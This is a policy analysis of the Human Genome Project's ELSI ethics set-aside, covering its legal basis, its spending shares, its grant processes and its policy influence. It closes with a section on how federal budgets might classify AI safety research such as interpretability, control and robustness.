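NIH first called for ELSI applications in March 1989, listing five broad questions, including what society could learn from precedents and how to involve the public. That October the genome office became the National Center for Human Genome Research, with its own budget and the power to award grants. A revised call in 1990 listed nine topics, including insurance, employment, privacy, patents and the history of eugenics. By September 1991 the centre had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences.

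NIH first set aside 3 percent of its genome budget and planned to reach 5 percent within three years, which it did in 1991. The Department of Energy had no set-aside until Senator Al Gore questioned one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Gore told him that reserving money "will be a signal of whether you are really taken seriously" and asked for a commitment comparable to NIH's. The department set aside 3 percent and kept it at that level.

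Until 1993 these percentages were only agency policy, and a new director could have dropped them. Watson resigned in 1992 after a dispute with the head of NIH over patents on gene fragments. In June 1993 *Public Law 103-43* (1993), the NIH Revitalization Act, wrote NIH's share into law. Its section on the genome centre, now in the U.S. Code, requires the director to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the money that Congress appropriates for the centre's purposes.

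Those purposes cover nearly everything the centre did: planning the genome project, funding research, training scientists, coordinating work with other countries and informing the public. The 5 percent is for the last purpose listed, which is to review and fund proposals on "the ethical and legal issues associated with the genome project", including patents. The word "social" does not appear, although social questions and public education were already a large part of the programme.

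The law also lets the director skip the minimum for ethics proposals in a given year by certifying to one House and one Senate committee that too few of them met the legal requirements for research proposals, such as peer review. Congress seems to have foreseen that a quota might otherwise push the centre into funding weak work.

The 5 percent minimum applied only to NIH, so the Department of Energy's 3 percent remained a matter of policy. The NIH centre became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997, and Congress kept the percentage when it amended the section in 2007. The section still refers to "the genome project", which ended in 2003.

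### Five percent of what?

Descriptions of the set-aside disagree about which total the percentage applies to. One of them is NHGRI's *ERPEG Final Report* (2000), in which a group of outside advisers, the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group, reviewed both agencies' programmes.

| Source | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | At least 5% | Money appropriated for the institute's purposes |
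| Jordan | 5% | The centre's budget |
| NHGRI, review of 2000 | 5% at NIH, 3% at Energy | NIH's research budget for the genome project, and Energy's funding for it |
| Department of Energy | 3% to 5% | Each agency's total genome budget |
| Dolan and colleagues | At least 5% | NHGRI's extramural research budget |

Extramural research is research that an agency pays universities and other outside institutions to do. In 1993 it hardly mattered whether the set-aside was calculated from the extramural budget or the whole budget, because the centre was only beginning to add its own laboratories. Francis Collins, who became director that year, had asked for them when he took the job.

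Whether ELSI's share is measured against the extramural budget or the whole appropriation matters more now. NHGRI spent $23 million on ELSI in 2021, which was 5.3 percent of its $437 million extramural budget. If the institute also spent more than $23 million on its own laboratories, staff and offices, which seems likely, its whole appropriation exceeded $460 million and ELSI grants received less than 5 percent of it.

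That might break the law, depending on how one reads "the amounts appropriated to carry out" the institute's purposes. The plainest reading includes money for the institute's own laboratories, whose scientists also study the structure and function of the genome. NHGRI might still reach 5 percent on that reading by counting ethics work by its own staff, though the law refers to funding "proposals", which sounds more like grants.

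### How a proposal became a grant

The two agencies ran separate programmes, and by 1999 they worked quite differently. The comparison comes from the advisers' review.

| | NIH | Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | Standing announcement, revised every few years, with three deadlines a year | Call reissued every year, with no deadlines |
| Application | Standard NIH research form, with separate grants for education and conferences | Flexible format |
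| Check that the proposal fits | ELSI staff | ELSI staff |
| Expert review | A panel that ELSI staff did not choose, then the institute's advisory council | Three experts, or a panel that ELSI staff assembled |
| Final decision | The institute's director | ELSI staff and a senior science official |
| Staff | Three programme directors | One person, who also ran two other programmes |
| Main subjects | Medical practice, health policy, training for health workers | Privacy, fair use of genetic information, public education |

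The Department of Energy's process depended heavily on one employee's time and judgement. NIH kept its staff out of the scoring, but its process was slow and its standard form suited large studies that collected data. The advisers thought the form might explain why so few lawyers, philosophers and economists had won grants. They suggested that NIH try grants of less than $50,000 a year, with project descriptions limited to 15 pages.

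NIH sometimes issued special calls for research on particular questions, including cystic fibrosis testing in 1991, testing for inherited cancer risk in 1994, and human genetic variation in 1999. The first grants usually came about a year after approval of the idea. The cancer call came out before scientists had found several of the genes it concerned, so researchers could study how to offer the tests while the tests were still new.

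By the end of fiscal 1999, NIH had supported more than 190 projects and conferences and the Department of Energy more than 95. They included surveys, clinical trials, legal analysis, school curricula, museum exhibits and public television series. The department had funded 23 research projects and 26 conferences on privacy and the ethics of genetic research, so nearly half of what it supported must have been in other areas, mainly education.

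NIH also spent ELSI money on two online reference services, including GeneClinics, which gave doctors information about genetic diseases. GeneClinics and many of the education projects would probably not have qualified under nanotechnology's primary-purpose rule.

From 1990 to 1997 a joint working group of ethicists, lawyers, geneticists and others advised both programmes. Nancy Wexler, a psychologist and genome researcher with a family history of Huntington's disease, was its first chair. The agencies paid for the group from their administrative budgets, so its costs were in addition to the 3 and 5 percent set-asides. It broke up after a dispute about its independence from the officials it advised.

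### What the agencies actually spent

Readers can check the percentages for the project's first ten years by adding up the Department of Energy's yearly budget figures for the two agencies.

| Fiscal 1990 to 1999 | ELSI spending | Genome budget | Actual share | Stated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $58m | $1,441m | 4.0% | 3%, then 5% from 1991 |
| Department of Energy | $18.2m | $656m | 2.8% | 3% |
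| Both | $76m | $2,097m | 3.6% | 3% to 5% |

The Department of Energy came close to its target. NIH spent a little over $58 million on ELSI, but it would have needed about $71 million to meet its stated percentages on its whole genome budget. The most likely explanation is that NIH applied the percentages only to its research grants. If it spent exactly 5 percent of its grant money on ELSI from 1991 on, grants would have made up about four fifths of the genome budget, with the rest going to its own laboratories and administration. The 1990 figures also fit this explanation. NIH spent $1.57 million on ELSI that year, which is 2.6 percent of its full genome budget of $59.5 million, or 3 percent of a slightly smaller amount.

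More recent years are easier to check because Dolan and colleagues give the extramural and ELSI budgets together. The third column is 5 percent of the second.

| Fiscal year | NHGRI extramural budget | 5 percent of it | ELSI budget | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $391m | $19.6m | $21m | 5.4% |
| 2019 | $405m | $20.3m | $21m | 5.2% |
| 2020 | $430m | $21.5m | $22m | 5.1% |
| 2021 | $437m | $21.9m | $23m | 5.3% |

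In 2020, for example, the minimum was $21.5 million and NHGRI budgeted $22 million. About $15 million went to projects researchers proposed on their own initiative, and about $7 million to projects NHGRI asked for. Training programmes accounted for about $4 million of the $22 million.

The extramural budget had grown by $25 million since 2019, which raised the minimum by $1.25 million without anyone having to argue that genetics had become more ethically troubling. But NHGRI never spent more than about $1.5 million above the minimum in these four years, so ELSI researchers could expect roughly what the law required. Anyone who wanted 10 percent would have had to persuade the institute to spend twice the legal minimum.

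A set-aside defined as a percentage also shrinks when the budget does. The Department of Energy's genome budget dropped from $90.1 million in 2002 to $64.2 million in 2003, the year the project ended. Three percent of that budget therefore dropped from $2.7 million to $1.9 million, even though a finished human sequence presumably raised more ethical questions than an unfinished one.

### Why the counting problems were different

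In nanotechnology, officials funded projects first and then decided which of them were safety research. NIH's ELSI staff decided before funding, when they checked whether an application fitted the call for proposals. An application that then won a grant from the ELSI budget counted as ELSI research. NIH therefore did not need to request data from a dozen agencies or search thousands of old grants by keyword. It also had less trouble with projects that fitted no heading, like the water filters in the nanotechnology total.

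The set-aside gave managers a different reason to classify projects generously. The director of NHGRI must by law spend at least 5 percent of the budget on ELSI research, so counting a borderline project as ELSI leaves more of the other 95 percent for genetics.

A single borderline project could have made up a large share of the set-aside, depending on how NHGRI counted it. In 1999 NHGRI's ELSI programme and NIH's heart, lung and blood institute agreed to sponsor a study of large-scale screening for hereditary haemochromatosis, a disease in which the body stores too much iron. The study would cost more than $30 million over five years and covered medical and technical questions as well as ethical ones. It is not clear how the institutes split the cost. A full year of the study cost about $6 million, and 5 percent of NIH's genome budget in 1999 was $11.3 million. If NHGRI had paid for the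 whole study and counted all of it towards the set-aside, a full year of it would have made up more than half of the 1999 amount. If NHGRI had counted only a fifth, the share would have been about a tenth.

The grant figures probably understate NIH's total ethics effort, because some of the work was outside the grant programmes. NHGRI opened a policy office in 1995 and a bioethics office for its own researchers in 1996, and other NIH institutes also began to pay for ethics research.

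A reserved budget also changes which proposals compete with one another. ELSI applications consistently scored lower than other NIH applications. The advisers attributed this partly to the difficulty of judging projects that combined law, genetics, ethics and sociology, especially as the review panel's membership changed between rounds. Many of these proposals would presumably have lost in open competition with laboratory science. The set-aside let them compete mainly among themselves, which protected a new field but gave NIH less reason to turn down the weaker proposals.

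### The programme today

The Department of Energy eventually closed its ELSI grant programme, while NHGRI has kept its own under the 5 percent rule. In 2004 the two agencies and NIH's child health institute set up the first four Centers of Excellence in ELSI Research. In 2020 NHGRI continued funding three centres, one at Oklahoma that studies research with Indigenous communities, one at Vanderbilt that studies genetic privacy, and one at Utah that studies the testing of whole populations. NHGRI also pays for a centre that collects ELSI research and helps others use it. According to Dolan and colleagues, ELSI spending was $18.9 million in 2016 and grew by about a fifth over the next five years.

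In January 2025 NHGRI posted its three current standing calls, which cover full research projects, exploratory projects and small grants. It therefore now offers the kind of small grant that its advisers wanted in 2000. Under the small-grant call, NIH (2025) accepts applied research and encourages but does not require applicants to work with communities. Granted AI's *Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Small Research Grant*, a copy of that call on a website for grant seekers, includes a later notice that NIH had updated the call "to align with agency priorities". The notice contains an instruction for applicants to reread the whole call but does not specify the changes.

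NHGRI has also tried to bring in institutions that receive little NIH money. AIM-AHEAD's *Building Partnerships and Broadening Perspectives to Advance Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications* (2026), posted in January, describes one such programme, which is open only to American organisations that received less than $30 million from NIH in each of the past three fiscal years.

NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) reports that the group's 10 to 12 outside advisers, who typically meet every quarter, met only twice in the year to May 2026. At their September 2025 meeting, they gave detailed comments on an analysis of everything the ELSI programme had funded.

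The three standing calls expire on 19 November 2026, and the last date for new applications is 20 October, according to NHGRI. NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), which went to the institute's advisory council in May, proposes to keep funding researcher-designed projects in four broad areas. In June NHGRI (2026) posted a forecast of the replacement call. A gap between the old calls and the new one would not suspend the 5 percent minimum, because the law does not tie it to any particular call.

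A change in how NHGRI pays for grants may affect the programme more. NIH's August newsletter, *Inside Extramural* (2026), reports that the institute is cutting back on calls for specific topics and using multi-year funding while it deals with staffing changes. Multi-year funding pays for several years of a project out of one year's budget.

Suppose every ELSI grant costs $1.5 million over three years. If NHGRI pays $500,000 a year for each, a $23 million budget supports 46 grants, about 15 of them new each year. If it switches to paying for new grants in full at the start, it must still pay about $15 million that year for the older ones, which leaves about $8 million, enough for five new grants instead of 15. NHGRI would still be spending 5 percent on ELSI, but far fewer researchers could start projects in the first year or two.

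## Was the genome ethics money well spent?

Some of the money was clearly well spent. The ELSI set-aside led to new guidance on how scientists should treat families in genetic studies and created a research field that has outlasted the genome project by more than twenty years. The evidence that it shaped federal law on genetic discrimination is much weaker, although the programme's supporters list that law among its results.

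### Did anyone check what counted?

GAO checked whether each project in the nanotechnology figure belonged there, but nobody seems to have done the same for ELSI's 3 to 5 percent. The genome agencies did commission outside reviews. The first, in 1996, was mainly about the working group that advised both ELSI programmes. The second, finished in 2000, covered the grants, but the reviewers looked for neglected subjects and administrative problems rather than projects that didn't belong in the total. An audit might have found some of those, because the set-aside also paid for museum exhibits and public television series.

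Critics do not seem to have disputed the counting either. They argued about what the money achieved, and sometimes about whether there was enough of it. According to Dolan and colleagues, the sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the working group in 1996, thought it absurd to spend 95 percent on mapping and sequencing and 5 percent on the social consequences, and suggested a 50:50 split.

### Research without a route into policy

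In their first five-year plan, the genome agencies committed themselves to developing "initial policy options" as well as to research, and they meant to define these options by 1995, according to *Human genome research and the public interest*, a 1994 article. The House Appropriations Committee also ordered the NIH's National Center for Human Genome Research to send Congress a plan that identified the main ethical and legal issues and proposed ways to deal with them. The centre responded with *The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Human Genome Research* (1991).

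By 1993 the programme had spent more than $10 million and could show only a round of introductory conferences and a first wave of academic publications, according to Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*. Juengst ran NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994 and defends it. When spending had reached about $20 million, some scientists and members of Congress were demanding "more solid returns", according to Hoke, in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates*.

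At a House hearing in October 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked NIH director Bernadine Healy what would happen if an ELSI paper contained a good idea for a law. She replied that anyone could read the paper, and that a proposal for legislation would go to the health secretary and perhaps on to the White House. She knew of no case where this had happened. In April 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the ELSI programmes had no process for turning research into recommendations. It proposed a separate advisory commission, funded with part of the ELSI grant money.

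Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, developed this criticism in a paper for the Institute of Medicine. She thought the programme supported academic research well, but the results appeared in journals and scholarly books that few policymakers would read, and nobody had the job of summarising them. The working group had seven members and no research staff, and the programme's employees were busy administering grants. She also thought peer review was a poor way to choose policy questions, because only people trained to write grant applications could take part.

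Her main example was cystic fibrosis. After scientists found the gene in the late 1980s, doctors could test healthy people for a mutation that could cause the disease in their children. The working group wanted trials before doctors offered the test widely. NIH asked for proposals in April 1991 and gave eight institutions a total of $1 million to start work in 1992. That August, before the researchers had results, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that carrier testing was already entering ordinary practice. By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and could detect 90 to 95 percent of carriers.

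Juengst replied that critics were looking for a single official channel when the programme used many. ELSI researchers could advise a professional society, brief an agency or embarrass a company in the press, depending on who had the power to act. He called the programme an "un-commission", a network of people who know the subject and can take up problems as they arise. He also pointed out that most of those who complained about the lack of a channel were campaigning for a new national bioethics commission, which gave them a reason to call the existing arrangement inadequate, though Juengst had an interest in the matter too.

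His best evidence concerns research on families. Scientists looking for a disease gene often study dozens of relatives, and the federal rules on human subjects did not cover some obvious questions, such as whether a researcher may ask one relative to recruit another or whether subjects should learn about early, unreliable results. At an ELSI conference in February 1991, scientists and members of patient groups raised these problems, which were not on the working group's list of priorities. A second meeting, in June 1992, showed that research teams had settled the questions separately and that some of their answers conflicted. That October the genome centre and the NIH office that interprets the rules brought geneticists and ELSI grantees together to write guidance.

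Within a year the office had added a chapter to the guidebook it sends to all institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. Johns Hopkins, the University of Utah and NIH's hospital had meanwhile adopted stricter policies after hearing that guidance was coming. An alliance of patient groups turned the new chapter into a brochure of questions for families to ask researchers, and sent it to its 200 member organisations.

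Hanna agreed that this work would protect families better, though she found the process painfully slow. She also credited the cystic fibrosis trials with setting a precedent for studying a genetic test's psychological effects as well as its accuracy. The National Cancer Institute later did this for a test of inherited cancer risk. The trials probably influenced doctors even before they finished, because the American Society of Human Genetics advised caution about carrier testing until the results were in.

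In these cases, the people who could act on the research were scientists, doctors or NIH officials, and they already took part in ELSI meetings. Insurers and members of Congress had much less reason to attend, and Hanna's criticism applies mainly to their decisions.

### Who could criticise the genome project?

ELSI researchers received funding from the programme they were supposed to examine. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, decided not to apply for grants to keep its views independent. Others feared that grants would make potential opponents dependent on the programme, or shift their attention from the genome project itself to the later uses of its results.

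Juengst thought the grant system protected researchers' independence well. Researchers chose their own questions, expert panels judged the applications, and NIH could not control what grantees published. Some grantees wrote critically about the genome project. Stephen Hilgartner studied how it set its priorities, and Dorothy Nelkin analysed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote it. One geneticist told Juengst's staff that he had never seen another federal science programme "that feeds the dogs that bite it". However, NIH once cancelled an ELSI conference grant that reviewers had approved, and reinstated it after a national controversy.

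He also gives an example of ELSI research slowing a scientific project. Population geneticists wanted to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous groups. At a workshop in March 1993, a historian with an ELSI grant correctly predicted that people in poorer countries would object, and NIH and the Department of Energy both declined to go ahead until the scientists had better relations with the people they wanted to study. The agencies did act cautiously, but the project was a proposed sequel to the Human Genome Project, and it was much easier for them to hold back on a new project than to stop one they had already staked their reputations on.

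Juengst accepts that the programme would not fund research on whether the public's money would do more good elsewhere, because it assumed from the start that mapping the genome was worthwhile. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, saw nothing wrong with this, since no one would trust the genome project's own assessment of whether it deserved funding. They were probably right, but it means that somebody outside the programme has to pay for that assessment.

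### How the working group ended

The agencies had less trouble with independent grantees than with independent advisers. Because Congress had complained about policy, Francis Collins, who took over the NIH genome centre in 1993, wanted a working group that could produce recommendations. He took money from his new laboratories to pay for two staff members, and added clinicians, genome scientists and representatives of the public to the group. It set up task forces, starting with one on genetic testing. Juengst thought this was a mistake, because people would judge a group that looked like a commission as if it were one, and it lacked a commission's authority and permanent status.

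The group and Collins soon disagreed about who was in charge. Early in 1996 he vetoed its plan for an anthology on the genetics of behaviour. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned that February, citing interference with its budget and its public positions. She also complained that he had added a genome scientist as a voting member without asking the group. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but thought its autonomy had to be limited because it was not a free-standing commission.

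In April 1996 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to evaluate the group. The NHGRI's *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* (1996) announced the committee's findings that December. The committee credited the group with important contributions, including its work on insurance, but thought its task was too broad for any single body. It recommended that one committee coordinate the ELSI grants, that NIH coordinate its own work on research ethics, and that a new advisory committee in the office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services deal with national policy. *Panel urges cloning ethics boards*, a news report in the journal *Science*, described this as a "radical overhaul". The remaining members of the working group resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

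Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have used the evaluation to get rid of a group that was setting its own agenda, or that the evaluation may simply have moved the group's policy work to more suitable places. For national policy, the second interpretation seems closer to the truth. The committee asked for a body that would answer to the secretary, who was above Collins, and in June 1998 the secretary created one to advise on genetic testing. Its successor lasted until 2011. But the groups that advised the ELSI programme after 1997 concentrated on its grants and priorities and did not set up their own task forces. Whatever Collins intended, the programme lost advisers who had been willing to oppose him in public.

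Members of Congress had asked for a body that was both independent and influential. The genome centre could fund independent scholars fairly easily because nobody took their books to be the centre's policy. But once its advisers began to recommend policy, the centre's director cared a good deal about what they recommended.

### A subsidy and a political tax

Most of the people who called ELSI a subsidy for bioethicists wanted the money spent on science or something more practical. In 1990 a senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to pay for the "vacuous pronunciamentos" of self-styled ethicists. Juengst answers that the programme's first $10 million or so was about what a single genome researcher, Eric Lander, received in 1993 alone. He also argues that people can't think clearly about genetic testing without research into how patients react to it, and that such research costs money.

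Lander made a better version of the complaint when he joked that the genome project was more likely to distort research in bioethics than in molecular biology. ELSI grants gave scholars a reason to work on genetics instead of, say, access to health care. Juengst concedes this but does not consider it a problem for genome scientists, who naturally want the best people to work on their subject. That is true, but it does not help the public. One remedy would have been similar programmes for other kinds of medical research, which an Institute of Medicine committee recommended in 1995. Genetics is still unusual among the American biological sciences in having such steady ethics funding.

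The money also went to a small group at first. Hanna found that nearly $900,000 of the first grants went to eight researchers, all white men in universities or science policy organisations. Some members of the working group received grants or worked on funded projects, though she found no evidence that they influenced the awards.

Other critics thought ELSI was political cover. Hanna reports that some observers called it an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson was willing to accept for the sake of his science. Watson warned the Department of Energy that Congress would "chop your head off" if it did not fund ethics. Andrews recalled him telling a meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Yet he also insisted on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist sceptical of the genome project, and in 1991 he suggested that ELSI's share could rise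 to 10 percent. Robert Cook-Deegan, who sat on the working group and later wrote a history of the project, told Hanna that Watson sincerely believed scientists should not settle these questions alone.

Watson's motives matter less than whether the programme made Congress complacent. Thomas Murray, another member of the working group, worried in 1992 that officials would relax if they believed ELSI had the ethical problems under control. At least one committee did not relax, since that year's House report called for a separate commission. But we cannot know how hard Congress would have pressed if the genome agencies had spent nothing on ethics.

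### Which results can be traced to the money?

The programme's defenders credit it with several changes in national policy. For each change, a record of somebody using an idea from ELSI research is more useful evidence than the fact that the research came first. The table draws on Juengst and on Dolan and colleagues.

| Change | Documented connection with ELSI | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
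| Guidance on family studies, 1993 | ELSI meetings raised the problem, and grantees helped with the answer | Little doubt |
| Employers may not use genetic tests to select applicants, 1995 | The working group asked for this in 1991, and grantees joined the negotiations | A Senate committee and the Justice Department also took part |
| President Clinton's health reform bill, 1993 | It included recommendations from an ELSI task force | Congress did not pass it |
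| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, 1996 | It followed the same task force's work | Mostly a matter of sequence |
| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, 2008 | Years of ELSI work on the subject | Many other supporters and a long delay |
| Supreme Court ruling against patents on natural DNA, 2013 | ELSI research informed an advisory report that became part of the evidence | The link is indirect |

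The second row shows how long influence can take. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 restricted medical examinations of job applicants, but it was unclear whether it covered a healthy person whose genes put her at risk of disease. In April 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, to cover such people. The commission refused. Hanna, writing before the outcome was known, thought the request had been a good use of the programme's information but expected little change. After years of negotiation, the commission had agreed by April 1995 that the Act covered genetic tests before employment. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI with influencing Congress to extend the Act, but according to Juengst it was the commission that changed its interpretation.

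The insurance task force, which included insurers, patients' groups and ELSI grantees, published its report in 1993. It recommended that everyone have basic health coverage at a price unaffected by any information about their health. Wexler, the working group's chair, explained the proposals at an awards dinner to Hillary Clinton, who led the White House work on health reform. They became part of the administration's bill, which Congress did not pass. This is good evidence that the task force had access to policymakers, but that access did not guarantee that its proposals would become law.

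The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is the achievement that matters most to the argument. It bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, a concern since the project began. ELSI researchers had worked on this problem. Lawyers funded by the Department of Energy drafted a model law on genetic privacy, which legislators in Maryland introduced as a bill in 1995. Dolan and colleagues list the Act among the programme's concrete outcomes.

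The studies they cite give limited support. One, by the drafters of the model law, dates from 1995. DeWeese's *The ELSI Research Program and Genetic Nondiscrimination Legislation* takes the right approach, comparing the texts of laws with evidence from people who helped make them, but she finished it in 2002, six years before the Act. By 2008 nearly every state had passed its own law on genetic discrimination or privacy, and Collins had urged Congress to act. Supporters argued that people were avoiding genetic tests and research because they feared discrimination. All this could have produced the Act without any ELSI grants.

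The Act also differs in substance from what the task force wanted. The task force proposed that insurers use neither genetic nor other medical information, because most diseases have both genetic and environmental causes and it saw little sense in separating the two. The Act protected only genetic information. Congress came closer to the task force's view in 2010, when the Affordable Care Act stopped health insurers from refusing people because of their medical history. That resemblance is not enough to credit ELSI with the 2010 law, and the case for crediting it with the 2008 Act relies partly on the same kind of resemblance. The programme probably helped to keep the subject in front of lawmakers and supplied some of their arguments, but nobody knows whether they would have passed the Act later, or in a different form, without it.

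ELSI had a more modest effect on the oversight of genetic testing. The working group's task force on genetic testing published its final report in September 1997, and the secretary's advisory committee took up the subject the next year, but both could only advise. Benowitz reports in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* that the Stanford geneticist Paul Billings thought ELSI had fallen short of creating a "regulatory arena" for genetics.

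### The research field

The clearest result of the set-aside is the field of ELSI research. Dolan and colleagues, who work in it, argue that apart from some narrow studies, there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology before the programme began. Researchers have since published thousands of articles and books. Other governments copied the idea. The Dutch government reserved 4 percent of a €189 million genomics budget in 2001, and Canada and South Korea also started programmes. These countries spent their own money, which suggests that they saw some value in the American example.

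A legal minimum can keep a field alive without making it useful, though, and some of the early criticisms never went away. In 2005 the programme's own advisers listed translating research into policy as a persistent problem, along with weak links to genome scientists and a lack of diversity among researchers. They thought a federal grant programme was legally unable to develop and present policy recommendations effectively, much as the House committee had concluded in 1992.

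The same advisers had suggested a division of labour in 2003. Scholars would produce the knowledge, and the institute's policy office would take it to policymakers. Dolan and colleagues support something similar. They think that requiring ELSI programmes to prove a direct effect on policy would be a mistake, but that funders should make clear whose job it is to carry the research further. Otherwise a philosopher with a three-year grant has to produce something "policy-relevant" without training, contacts or much time. Their proposal seems sensible and would probably cost little compared with the grants.

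### What nanotechnology took from the model

Nanotechnology's planners could draw on the genome programme's experience, and in 2005 Erik Fisher published an article on the lessons of ELSI for their research on societal implications. Congress had included such research in its 2003 nanotechnology law without setting aside a fixed sum for it, and had told officials to integrate it into ordinary projects where they could. The genome agencies had instead funded ELSI research through separate grants, with separate reviewers and a protected budget.

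The two programs nonetheless devoted similar shares of their budgets to this work. Agencies planned to spend about $38 million on education and ethical, legal and other social questions in nanotechnology in 2007, or 3.0 percent of the initiative's total. In the 1990s the genome agencies spent 3.6 percent on ELSI, which also included education. The comparison is rough because nobody audited the $38 million figure, and it covers only one year's plans.

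Some countries applied the genome model to nanotechnology more directly. Norway's nanotechnology programme, NANO2021, allocated 2 to 5 percent of its funding to research on ethical, legal and social aspects.

The American nanotechnology working group was made up of officials, including regulators, while the genome group was mainly outside experts. These experts were freer to criticise the agencies, but they had to persuade regulators from outside, as they did over four years with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Neither group could make an agency act on its advice.

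## Which AI projects would be hard to classify as safety research?

The hardest AI projects to classify would be those that make AI both safer and more useful, such as research on reliability, testing and interpretability (explaining why a model produces a particular output). Projects that use AI to protect people from other dangers are easier to exclude in principle, but they cost enough to distort any total that includes them. The government's tables of AI spending have no line for safety, so no federal official has to make these decisions yet.

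### How the government reports AI research

AI spending appears in the budget crosscut of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which covers federal research on computing, networks and software. The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), came out in May 2026, a year after the budget request it describes.

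Officials divide the $7.8 billion request for 2026 among 12 program component areas, of which AI is the largest. Robotics, cybersecurity and other areas also include AI work. Agencies report those programmes in full under their own areas, then estimate the AI portion in a separate table. The government's AI total is the sum of the AI area and these estimates.

| Fiscal year | AI category | AI work in other categories | Total |
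|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $2,237m | $1,674m | $3,911m |
| 2025, estimate | $2,357m | $1,834m | $4,191m |
| 2026, request | $1,834m | $989m | $2,823m |

The 2026 request is a third lower than the 2025 estimate. The Council explains that agencies usually spend more on high-priority research than they request and are also looking for savings.

Nanotechnology agencies never had common guidance on apportioning, so the separate table is an improvement, but its figures may be rough. NIH accounts for $576 million of the $989 million in the 2026 column. In each of the three years, it counted 40.3 percent of its spending on data management and 37.7 percent of its spending on human interaction with computers as AI. NIH staff probably estimated these fractions once and applied them to every year. The table also omits the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk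 military research. DARPA requested $195.6 million for cybersecurity, and at least some of that work probably involves AI.

The total can also change considerably between editions. An earlier NITRD table put AI research in 2024 at about $3.0 billion, using the amounts Congress had enacted. The latest supplement lists $3.9 billion for the same year. A safety share calculated from the newer total would be nearly a quarter lower, even with the same safety spending.

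None of the tables shows safety spending separately. NITRD's 2026 definitions for agencies include "ensuring safety and security" and ethical, legal and societal implications in the AI category, along with basic methods, datasets, testing and standards. The supplement lists six focus areas for AI. One is the security and resilience of AI systems, which includes interpretability and controllability, but the Council does not give an amount for any of the six. Bergeson and Hutton (2026) point out in *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* that the nanotechnology supplement for the same budget still shows spending on responsible development separately.

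### Did money follow the AI Action Plan?

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommends a technology development programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Control means keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set, and adversarial robustness means that it keeps working properly when someone tries to make it fail. According to the Insurance Journal (2025), the plan also recommends prioritising fundamental advances in these fields. That September the White House (2025) included all three subjects in its memo on research priorities for the 2027 budget but assigned them no money.

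DARPA and NSF announced the programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. It will pay university teams to work on 15 research challenges in the three fields, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST. DARPA expects each project to last up to a year and cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. It received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their expertise. Neither agency gave a total budget in its public description of the programme, and an early version of the forum's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

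If DARPA made ten awards of $3 million in a year, the total would be $30 million, or about 1 percent of the $2.8 billion AI request. This is only an illustration, since the actual share would depend on the number of awards.

CAISI does have a published funding figure, $10 million for 2026, according to Almeida's *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House science committee approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it. Even if the bill passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money.

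Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* describes a pledge nearly twice the size of the whole AI request for 2026. There is no comparable figure for interpretability, control and robustness together, so someone would have to sort the projects to produce one. Under the primary-purpose rule, only projects mainly about risks that AI itself creates would count.

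### AI that protects people from other dangers

NSF counted water filters and soil clean-up in the nanotechnology safety total. The closest AI equivalents are projects that use AI to stop computer attacks or prevent accidents. For example, NIST led a team that built an AI model to find safe evacuation routes during a fire. The model could save lives, but AI does not cause the danger it addresses, so the project does not meet the primary-purpose rule.

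NITRD already has a rule for sorting research between its AI and cybersecurity categories. Research on security problems unique to AI, such as exploiting flaws in an AI system's goals, belongs under AI, while research that uses AI to support cybersecurity belongs under cybersecurity.

The supplement's descriptions of the two categories are less clear-cut. The cybersecurity category particularly emphasizes making AI itself secure, although NITRD's rule would put most of that work in the AI category. The AI category also includes work on countering cyber threats that use AI. The AI work that agencies reported under cybersecurity ($65.6 million in the 2026 request) may therefore include both kinds.

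The cybersecurity figure is a poor measure of safety spending. Using it that way would suggest that the safety share fell from 4.8 percent in 2025 to 2.3 percent in 2026. But about half of the fall in dollars comes from one health research agency, ARPA-H, which reported $65.9 million of AI work under cybersecurity for 2025 and nothing for 2026.

NIST also publishes projects of both kinds. One recent item on its website covers practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, a risk that comes from AI. Another is a proposal to use AI to analyse how well organisations follow NIST's cybersecurity framework, which would be a useful application of AI. *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance US Manufacturing Productivity*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes another such application, a new centre that will use AI to protect critical infrastructure.

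Some agencies are developing physical safety standards for robots that work alongside people. This is research on a risk that AI creates if the robot's own decisions can hurt someone. NITRD puts robots in a separate category from AI, even when they use AI, so a safety count that covered only the AI category would miss this research. The Department of Transportation also has robotics activities but reports no funding for them.

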